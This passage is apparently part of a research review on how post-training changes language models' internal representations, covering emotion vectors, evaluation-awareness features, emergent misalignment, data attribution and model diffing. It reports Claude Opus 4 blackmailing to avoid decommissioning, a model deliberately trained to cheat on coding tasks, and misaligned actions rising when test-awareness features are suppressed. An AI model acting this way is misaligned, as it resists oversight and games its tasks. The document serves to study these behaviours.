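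However, this test mostly measures the difference between good and bad. Its result would be much the same if post-training had preserved that difference but altered finer ones, such as those between brooding and gloomy or between reflective and sad. The changes that Anthropic reports depend on these finer distinctions. Anthropic already has what it needs to check them more directly. It could run the original stories through the base model, build a second set of vectors, and report the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each emotion.

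Anthropic also cites as support its system card's finding that representations stay stable across post-training. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, then applied it to other snapshots. They report that its reconstruction error and sparsity "remained stable". But the comparison ran from an early post-training snapshot to the final model, so it doesn't cover changes between the base model and that early snapshot.

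The step from the base model to post-training may matter most. Heidari and colleagues tracked an evaluation-awareness direction in OLMo 3 and found that it changed noticeably between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, but hardly at all afterwards. If Claude followed the same pattern, the SAE would transfer well between post-training snapshots even though the directions had changed earlier. The assumption is probably good enough for broad claims about positive and negative emotions, but claims about individual emotions are less secure.

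### What changed between two post-training snapshots

The snapshot comparison in the system card measured which SAE features became more or less active during post-training. The researchers ran both snapshots on eight datasets, averaged each feature's activity over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much they had changed. They found minimal change on pretraining-style documents and large changes on random chat questions, though the large changes were mostly in features for the format of a conversation, such as the label before a user's message.

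The most interesting changes appeared on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic highlights four features whose activity grew.

| Feature | What activates it, or the words it promotes | Where it ranked among the largest increases |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms | 1st on artificial temptation scenarios and on research sabotage |
| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate or nonsensical text | 1st on the blackmail tests |
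| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussion of AI risk and related websites | 2nd on the blackmail tests |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes words such as "fictional" | 7th on the blackmail tests |

Anthropic interprets this as growing internal awareness of being tested, which fits the model's more frequent statements that a scenario was a test. On the artificial scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there. But the researchers chose the four features because they were easy to connect to evaluation awareness, and the same top-ten lists include features for word fragments, JavaScript syntax and the colons in structured data.

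Some evidence suggests that features like these matter. When the researchers suppressed vectors related to test awareness, including these four, the rate of misaligned actions on 100 artificial scenarios rose from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, depending on the vector. Ten random features of equal size produced no misaligned actions.

A feature that becomes more active isn't necessarily new. Sonnet 4.5 surely represented fiction before post-training, so post-training probably changed when it treats a situation as fictional. This SAE, like any that is reused, can also miss concepts that formed after it was trained.

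Some features became less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection decreased the most, whereas the "reflective" vector rose in the emotion study. The two results needn't conflict, because one compares the final model with an early post-training snapshot and the other compares it with the base model, and a reflective mood is not the same as talk about being an AI. But a reader going by the labels alone would draw opposite conclusions about whether post-training made Claude more introspective.

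Anthropic also compared the models' outputs with a method called logit diff amplification. It exaggerates whatever has changed by choosing each next token from

logits = target + α(target − earlier).

With α = 0 this is the target model, and with α = 1 every difference from the earlier model is doubled. Amplification made the model recognise tests sooner and more often, and made it blunter. However, the published examples use Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 may differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so the examples don't show which stage caused the changes.

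### The Assistant's reactions move into the user's message

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to read the words that an activation inclines a model to say. Their Jacobian lens starts from the effect of a small change in an activation h on the model's final vectors, at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then compute

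scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that turns final vectors into scores for tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are ones that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because it removes effects that depend on a particular context.

They applied the lens to a production Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. Halfway through the user's message, the top words in the production model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe". In the base model, the top words at that point were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

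The researchers found the same pattern in nine prompts where a user mentions a death while asking about something practical. Both models wrote similarly sympathetic replies, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly in both as they wrote. In the finished model, these words also ranked highly during the user's message. Two models can therefore prepare much the same answer at different times, and comparing their outputs would miss this difference.

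Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this happens because the finished model no longer needs to predict the user's next words, so it can use those tokens to prepare its own reply. If they're right, the change depends more on which tokens post-training rewards than on what the examples contain. It also complicates the emotion study, because if the base model prepares its reply later, its readings at the colon may differ partly because the tone of that reply isn't yet determined.

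This is compatible with Laubrock's finding that post-training barely changed the activations at the text tokens in open models, because a model can keep its representation of the user's text and add its own reaction to it. Laubrock tested whether a probe for one existing property still worked, while Gurnee and colleagues looked for additional content.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs that the model monitors itself. When the finished model played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly just before its reply, which never happened in the base model on the same transcripts. In a third test, they asked both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models failed to keep the idea out of their activations. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials in the finished model and 17% in the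 base model, and "damn" in 82% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues call this a tentative sign of metacognition, but acknowledge that the instruction itself might trigger these words, whether or not the model fails.

They argue that this set of readable, widely used representations works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious thought in humans. They also find it in the base model, and conclude that pretraining creates the workspace while post-training installs the Assistant's point of view. The claim about pretraining, like the one about the attention heads for sycophancy, concerns the training stage rather than the data used in it.

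### How far to trust comparisons that only the developer can run

Anthropic chose the prompts, word lists and examples in all three studies and published the studies itself. It also asked outside experts to comment on the July paper and collected their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the company revised its report, partly in response to their questions. But they are neuroscientists commenting on a theory of consciousness, and scrutinizing that theory does not replace rerunning the comparison between checkpoints.

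Outsiders can still test whether the findings hold in other models. The Jacobian lens needs only a model's weights, and readouts for some open models are already online. OLMo 3 would suit this test well because its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. If the Assistant's reactions also moved into the user's message in OLMo 3, comparing the checkpoints could show at which stage this happened. A failure to find the effect would be harder to interpret, since the effect might appear only in larger models.

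Not every release includes such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has no section on the model's internals like the one in Sonnet 4.5's card. Anthropic did use internal probes for evaluation awareness, but compared the results with those of another finished model, Claude Mythos 5, rather than with earlier snapshots. Anthropic also mentions that the Sonnet 5 training run was "flagged as unhealthy in its second half", which may have affected the model's factual accuracy. Comparing snapshots from before and after the problem began would be a natural way to find out whether it did.

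The more basic limitation is that none of these comparisons between a base model and its assistant varied the pretraining data, so even if developers disclosed everything about both checkpoints, that wouldn't show what Claude would be like if it had been pretrained on different data.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of data from those of post-training, because it changes the text a model is trained on. They examined four checkpoints from an earlier study in which Anthropic had deliberately produced a model that cheats on programming tasks. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second had trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, the third had then gone through reinforcement learning on code, and the fourth had also had safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted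 words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's output.

These words were almost absent in the baseline, but common after training on the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on code made them more common, and safety training then reduced them without removing them. However, the developers chose these documents to produce this behaviour and added them by fine-tuning a model that had already been pretrained. The same documents scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data might have a much weaker effect.

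## Can a feature be traced to the pretraining documents that formed it?

A researcher who has found a latent that drives some behaviour can run a large collection of text through the model and see which documents activate the latent most. Even if most of them are speeches by villains, this doesn't establish that the model learned the latent from such speeches during pretraining. Activations only show how the finished model processes a document, and a villain's speech written after training would activate the latent too.

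Researchers have developed this reasoning most fully for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, such as health and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it on 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious or unethical answers. After training on incorrect advice about mathematics, science, health or cars, 56% to 71% of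 its answers were misaligned. Training on insecure code raised the rate to 20%, and training on correct advice had no such effect.

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base model, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They chose that data because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form in pretraining. They compared each latent's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most, keeping the steering weak enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The table shows the four latents with the largest effects.

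| Latent | Texts that activate it most | Misaligned answers when steering GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcasm by fictional characters | 23% |

Subtracting the toxic persona direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent's increase also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and was visible when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, before any misaligned answers appeared. This is strong evidence that the latent contributes to the behaviour, but it doesn't account for all of it. Steering with the toxic persona produced no factual errors on a separate test, while the models trained on incorrect advice failed that test 61% to 92% of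 the time.

The evidence that the latent comes from pretraining is weaker. Wang and colleagues found the latent with an SAE trained on the base model, so the base model's activations probably contained something like it. OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers, although a reward carries far less information than thousands of written answers. They suggest that the training used a representation the model already had. They consider it plausible that pretraining taught the model a range of personas, but they did not test this.

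The villains' quotes don't test it either. The researchers took their example texts from WebText, an open collection of web pages, and from a public set of chats with language models, not from the data used to train the SAE. In the chats, the latent was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. These examples help explain what the latent represents, but they are weak evidence of how it formed.

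### The assistant in a dictionary of the base model

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same SAE to examine the latents that had decreased most after the bad fine-tuning, several of which relate to giving advice or answering questions. Steering with the one that had decreased most left every misaligned model giving less than 1% misaligned answers and less than 1% incoherent ones. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when steered in the opposite direction. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona as an active driver of misalignment.

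OpenAI calls the latent that had fallen furthest the "assistant persona" feature. On web pages, it is most active on practical explanations for consumers. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is stronger than any other latent. How-to articles may well have supplied the persona's tone, but post-training presumably linked that tone to the start of an assistant's reply, so the web pages alone could give a misleading picture of how GPT-4o's assistant persona formed.

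The choice of dictionary also limits what either study could find. An SAE trained only on the base model can miss features that post-training created, so finding latents that already suited the base model doesn't show that post-training added nothing important. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly, and they accept that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders.

### Villains on a million web pages

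In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and then searched for the source of the features. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and picked features that had become stronger and whose descriptions sounded relevant. They then steered the aligned models with these features, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, as in OpenAI's study.

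| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

(The last column uses the paper's separate results for each subject. The paper's summary gives lower maxima for Llama and Qwen, which makes steering look stronger than fine-tuning in Llama.) Most of the chosen features did little, but random features from the same pool did almost nothing. In the three models with this control, the random features' best rates averaged 0.20% or less, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen features.

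Vetter and colleagues argue that if such features exist before the harmful fine-tuning, they must come from pretraining. But all four models had already been through their developers' post-training. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 activates on attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Google may have trained Gemma to refuse such requests, and the feature could have formed or changed during that training.

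To find matching documents, the researchers ran one million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by each feature's average activation. The developers of these models don't disclose their pretraining data, so the pages came from the corpus of OLMo 3. Many of the top pages were fan-site descriptions of villains or blog posts about politics and morality. Others were about domination and abuse, including first-person accounts by victims. The top pages for sarcasm features had little in common except their tone.

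A list of the top 1,000 pages can also mislead about where a feature came from, because it ranks pages by how strongly they activate the feature and ignores how common each kind of page is. Suppose 1,000 pages about villains activate a feature at strength 10, and a million pages about ordinary quarrels activate it at strength 1. If a page's contribution to learning grew in proportion to its activation, the quarrel pages would have contributed 100 times as much as the villain pages, but none of them would appear in the list.

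### Can the pages make a model misaligned?

When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 pages they had found for a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. So the pages can strengthen a feature the model already has.

For three of the features, they then tested whether human writing could cause emergent misalignment. They filtered the top 50,000 pages, had a language model write a user request for each one, and kept 1,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to preserve the content and tone, removed leftover web formatting from the pages. The highest rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on these pairs was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent. With gentler training, the answers were more coherent but almost never misaligned.

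The result was different when GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent answers 9.58% of the time. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time after training on pairs inspired by the pages found for Gemma 3. Both misalignment rates are still far below the 35% that Gemma 3 reached after training on harmful medical advice.

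Synthetic pairs inspired by random pages also caused some misalignment, 3.96% in Gemma 3 and 3.75% in Gemma 2. At the same learning rate, pairs inspired by the selected pages caused 10.42% and 6.25%. Vetter and colleagues say that the content of the pages accounts for most of the effect, but this holds only for Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, the pairs inspired by random pages caused more than half as much misalignment as those inspired by the selected pages.

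The researchers acknowledge that the human-written pages may have failed because of their format. An assistant model is tuned to answer questions, so training it on blog posts may mostly disrupt its answers. Separating the effect of the format from that of AI-written phrasing would require training on harmful answers written by people. The researchers offer one possible interpretation, that the synthetic pairs attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role.

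None of these experiments identifies the pages that formed the features. A page could have helped form a feature early in pretraining yet have no useful effect on the finished assistant. A synthetic answer that didn't exist during pretraining can still strengthen a feature. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational and say they lacked the resources to filter or add such pages during pretraining. Anthropic's claim that Claude learned its emotion vectors from human-written text has the same gap.

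### Estimating what a document taught

To show that some documents formed a feature, a researcher needs evidence that the feature would have been weaker, or would have appeared later, without them. The direct test is to repeat pretraining without the documents, which varies the pretraining side of the two-by-two design. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. If f measures the property of interest and L(z) is the loss on a training document z, the estimated effect on f of giving z slightly more weight in training is

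influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the extra emphasis on z would move the weights, and the product with ∇f estimates how much that movement would change f.

A document can therefore activate a feature strongly and have almost no influence on it. If the model already predicts the document well, for instance, ∇L(z) will be small. The score also depends on when the researcher computes it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it. The calculation is also approximate. For a model with 160 million parameters, H has about 26 quadrillion entries, so researchers replace it with a simpler matrix.

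Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to trace individual parts of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters to pretraining data, and checked the results by retraining. Their main example was the induction head, an attention head that makes B more probable after A if B followed A earlier in the text. For f, they used a measure of how well a head does this, and they computed the gradients only for that head's weights.

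Researchers scored all the training samples from the period in which induction heads emerge for their influence on these heads, then reran that part of training with up to 10% of the samples removed or repeated. Removing the most influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples made almost no difference. Models with stronger induction heads also became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

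Many of the influential samples were LaTeX, XML or database records, and some were meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters. Induction heads are also most active on repetitive text, so in this case the documents that activate a component probably overlap with those that help to form it. Activation can be a useful clue, but retraining was needed to confirm that these samples mattered.

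The heads ended up about equally strong in all the retrained models. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the samples during the critical period. They conclude that induction heads form from the training data as a whole, and that influential samples mainly change how quickly the heads form. If a persona feature forms in the same way, there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment gives some support to this, since a probe could decode toxicity even from the model pretrained without the added 4chan text, though somewhat less accurately.

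The analogy may fail, however, because villains appear less often in pretraining data than repetition does. Chen and colleagues also computed influence scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but couldn't afford to retrain them, and their work on SAE features is preliminary. Their retraining experiments therefore don't test features as complex as a toxic persona.

Coalson and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to it, the toxic output of Pythia-160M. According to Matlin and colleagues, removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. The documents' influence scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then penalised the model during pretraining for learning roughly 2% of the tokens,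 which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. A whole document was apparently too coarse a unit. But the penalty does more than remove the tokens, so its success doesn't show what the model would have been like without them.

Influential text may also look unrelated to the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026), a study of fine-tuning data, found that standard influence functions gave high scores to examples with similar syntax. Its own method, which uses interpretable structures such as SAE features, found examples closer in meaning to the behaviour. The study reports that removing the examples chosen by either method reduced misalignment. Similarity in meaning makes examples more believable as causes, but the effect of removing them is better evidence that they mattered.

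### Retraining is affordable after pretraining

Post-training datasets are small enough for researchers to test such rankings repeatedly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 assistant on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then retrained it 12 times for each way of filtering the data. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

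The decrease is small because the examples can largely replace one another. Training on a random 5% of them, about 300 examples, caused at least as much misalignment as training on the full set. A removal test can therefore make a harmful example look unimportant when many others have the same effect, and the problem should be worse in a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens. The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model helped somewhat to filter data for another, but worked best on the model that produced them.

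Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. After preference optimisation, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It did so in 7.63% of attempts, while the checkpoint before this stage almost never did. For each of the 378,341 pairs of answers in the preference data, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the rejected answer from the average on the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the harmful change, then retrained from the earlier checkpoint with modified data.

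| Change to the data | Pairs chosen by activations | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 4.96% |

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful and the preferred answer complied with it. Swapping random pairs also lowered the rate, so the drop to 1.66% isn't entirely due to choosing the right pairs. The results for removal are clearer. This method uses activations, but it is better suited to attribution than a list of top documents, because the difference between a pair's two answers approximates the direction training pushes the model.

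Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $30. Xiao and Aranguri could check the ranking by retraining because OLMo 2's developers had released the preference data, the training code and the checkpoint from just before preference optimisation.

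## What can an outsider conclude about a closed model?

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has the data, code and checkpoints needed to repeat Xiao and Aranguri's experiment on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can still argue by analogy from open models or run experiments on the closed model's answers.

### The argument from open models

The analogy has three premises:

1. In open models, comparing the base model with the post-trained one shows a certain pattern, such as a truthfulness probe that works on both.
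2. The developer of the closed model made it in a similar way.
3. The closed model's size and the amount of its post-training don't change the pattern.

If all three are true, the closed model probably shows the pattern too.

The first premise has good support only when the pattern is narrow. Du and colleagues found that a truthfulness direction carried over in two model families, but a refusal direction mostly didn't. Supervised fine-tuning repaired negation in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, but mainly at different places in the prompt. Results from open models therefore don't support a general rule that post-training leaves representations unchanged, so an outsider has to start from evidence about the particular property in question.

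The second premise is true in outline, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, but the details can differ in ways that matter. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. One method, used before reinforcement learning, trains the model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. An outsider can't learn what such documents do to a model's representations by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other companies' base models may respond differently to the same methods.

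The third premise has the least evidence. The table lists the sizes of the models behind the main comparisons of base and post-trained models.

| Finding | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness direction carries over (Du and colleagues) | 7B | 8B |
| Refusal direction often doesn't (Du and colleagues) | 0.5B | 9B |
| A base SAE usually fits the chat model (Kissane and colleagues) | 0.5B | 7B |
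| Most "chat-only" latents are false or doubtful (Minder and colleagues) | 1B | 8B |
| Answers about authorship get worse while probes still work (Laubrock) | 4B | 12B |
| Reinforcement learning barely changes CKA (Runwal and colleagues) | 8B | 8B |
| Fine-tuning reshapes an evaluation-awareness direction (Heidari and colleagues) | 7B | 32B |
| Tuned upper layers depend on tuned lower layers (Zhou) | 4B | 32B |
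| Steering makes a base model reason better (Venhoff and colleagues) | 0.5B | 32B |
| Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 7B | 671B |
| Emotion vectors apply to both checkpoints (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size undisclosed | Same model |

Only the last two rows may include models with more than 32 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights rather than activations. Some of the studies that varied model size found that it affected the results. For example, Venhoff and colleagues' steering closed less of the gap on harder mathematics in the larger models. Even developers can't assume that findings from smaller models hold for larger ones. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller Haiku and Sonnet models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

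### Larger open models

Outsiders could test the third premise on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero (671 billion parameters, 2025) and Arcee's Trinity Large (400 billion, 2026) have public base checkpoints. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* called it the largest open-weight model available when the preview came out, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion.

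DeepSeek's model card gives benchmark scores for a V4-Pro base model of the same size, which shows that DeepSeek has this checkpoint but not that anyone else can download it. Even if the weights are available, they won't fit in the 640 GB of GPU memory on a server with eight 80 GB H100s, because 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. A researcher could run the two checkpoints one after the other and save their activations, so the comparison would be expensive but feasible for a well-funded lab.

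V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only some of its subnetworks, called experts, with only 49 billion of the model's parameters active for any one token. Post-training could change a token's activations by sending it to different experts, even if the experts themselves stayed the same. Nearly all the models in the table are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, so they can't show this effect.

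SemiAnalysis gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview of V4-Pro and 1.7 trillion for the August release. Before attributing a difference between the August model and the preview's base to post-training, a researcher would have to check that the August model descends from that base.

### Comparing unrelated models

A researcher without the right base checkpoint might compare the finished model with an unrelated one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted the crosscoder for this purpose. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

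An ordinary crosscoder favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. Theirs divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The reconstructions are

x̂ = Σ fⱼaⱼ and ŷ = Σ fⱼbⱼ,

where the first sum covers only A's own latents and the shared ones, and the second covers only B's own and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. The researchers used a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama and Qwen, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up corresponding stretches of text.

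The researchers found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but suppressing the latent produced a more truthful answer, and amplifying it produced propaganda. In Llama, amplifying a latent for American exceptionalism produced claims of American superiority. GPT-OSS had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The researchers had expected the political latents because of earlier research, but not the copyright one.

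They tested whether the shared latents correspond by taking directions for traits such as sycophancy, found in Llama by another method, and translating them into Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction had much the same effect as the original had in Llama. They also tested the crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two older designs did, but it usually produced more false positives.

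For the real models, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder. They translated a supposedly exclusive latent through this map and steered the second model with the result. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how similar the effect was to the original latent's effect on the first model, and the researchers subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. The political and copyright latents all scored 5, the maximum. But the map minimises average error, so it may translate a rare direction badly even when the second model has an equivalent, and a high score could reflect a poor translation.

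Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's representation of agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party, not that Llama lacks the concept. They say most of the latents labelled exclusive don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for screening. The main political findings were fairly stable. Over five runs with different random seeds or numbers of exclusive latents, the Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American one four times. Narrower latents, such as those about Taiwan's status, appeared in two or three.

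Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the project, acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show which training stage produced a latent. Qwen might have learned to agree with the Party from Chinese web pages in pretraining, or from post-training that taught it to avoid certain subjects. The similar latent that the researchers found in the DeepSeek model is not a fully independent replication, because DeepSeek built that model by training the Qwen3-8B base model on the output of the larger R1. Either the shared base or similar restrictions in the two post-training datasets would explain the similar latents. The Qwen3-8B base model is public, so researchers could look for the latent's direction there and test whether it changes the base model's answers.

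Outsiders can't run this comparison on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because it needs the activations of both models. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic said that the team hadn't yet applied the method to frontier models, but suggested that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy that OpenAI introduced in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But that would require comparing two versions of one model, and in preliminary experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered the same symmetry between exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reported.

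### When similar models are poor substitutes

If a developer confirmed that its closed model represents text much as some open model does, an outsider might study the open model instead. However, models with similar activations can still work differently.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across pairs of models, average representational similarity (CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently, so findings about early layers should transfer between models better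 than findings about late ones.

The size of the drop is uncertain, since another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Usama and Chang also measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where the late layers compute the first word of the reply. Two models that reason alike but begin their replies differently could look dissimilar at that token.

High similarity is also weak evidence of what models have learned. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. CKA's upward bias in small samples may inflate the first figure, but the untrained models were also more similar on a measure based on each problem's nearest neighbours. Much of the resemblance between models may therefore come from their shared transformer design.

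Usama and Chang next trained probes to predict whether one model's answers were correct, then applied them to another model. The probes were right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. A probe trained on an open model could therefore appear to transfer to another model yet reveal almost nothing about what drives that model's answers.

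Usama and Chang found that models were more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most solved. The difference in CKA was 0.067 in the smaller models and 0.062 with the two largest. They describe this as stability over three orders of magnitude, but their largest model is only 48 times the size of the smallest. The same pattern appeared in four base models, so instruction tuning can't be its only cause. Neither test compares the same model before and after post-training.

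Representational similarity predicts how well two models work together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested 276 pairs of 23 open models, including each model paired with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word clue and its partner tried to guess the secret word. Their statistical model predicted about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar one. More similar pairs also produced less novel writing. These results are for pairs, so two models that cooperate well may still behave differently when tested separately.

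The least similar pair was the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, with an average CKA of 0.106 over all pairs of layers. Models from the same family were usually more similar than that, but an outsider still can't assume that a closed model resembles an open one just because the same company made both. Checking would require the closed model's activations, which the outsider doesn't have.

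### Working back from blackmail

The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 is a good test case for what an outsider can learn about the source of a behaviour from the model's answers alone, because Anthropic has published an explanation and some of the experiments behind it.

An outsider with access to a model's outputs can test how they change with the prompt. By changing only the prompt, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves more when the AI isn't called Claude, so the behaviour depends partly on the character the model is playing. This fits Anthropic's view that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. But the misbehaviour could also have come from reinforcement learning, with safety training suppressing it mainly in the Claude character.

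The model's stated reasons don't settle the question either. In one published example, it writes that being decommissioned would stop it from serving American interests, its goal in the test, and calls blackmail "an ethical gray area". It doesn't mention stories about AI, but a model can continue a familiar plot without naming it.

An outsider could also compare models from different developers. Anthropic (2026) tested frontier models from six companies in simulations of harmful behaviour. If models from every company failed in the same way, a common cause would be more likely. That cause could be web text, but it could also be similar post-training or training on other companies' model outputs.

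Anthropic had pretrained Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data can't have included it. But the data for a model pretrained in 2026 probably does, and that model might behave well because it recognises the test.

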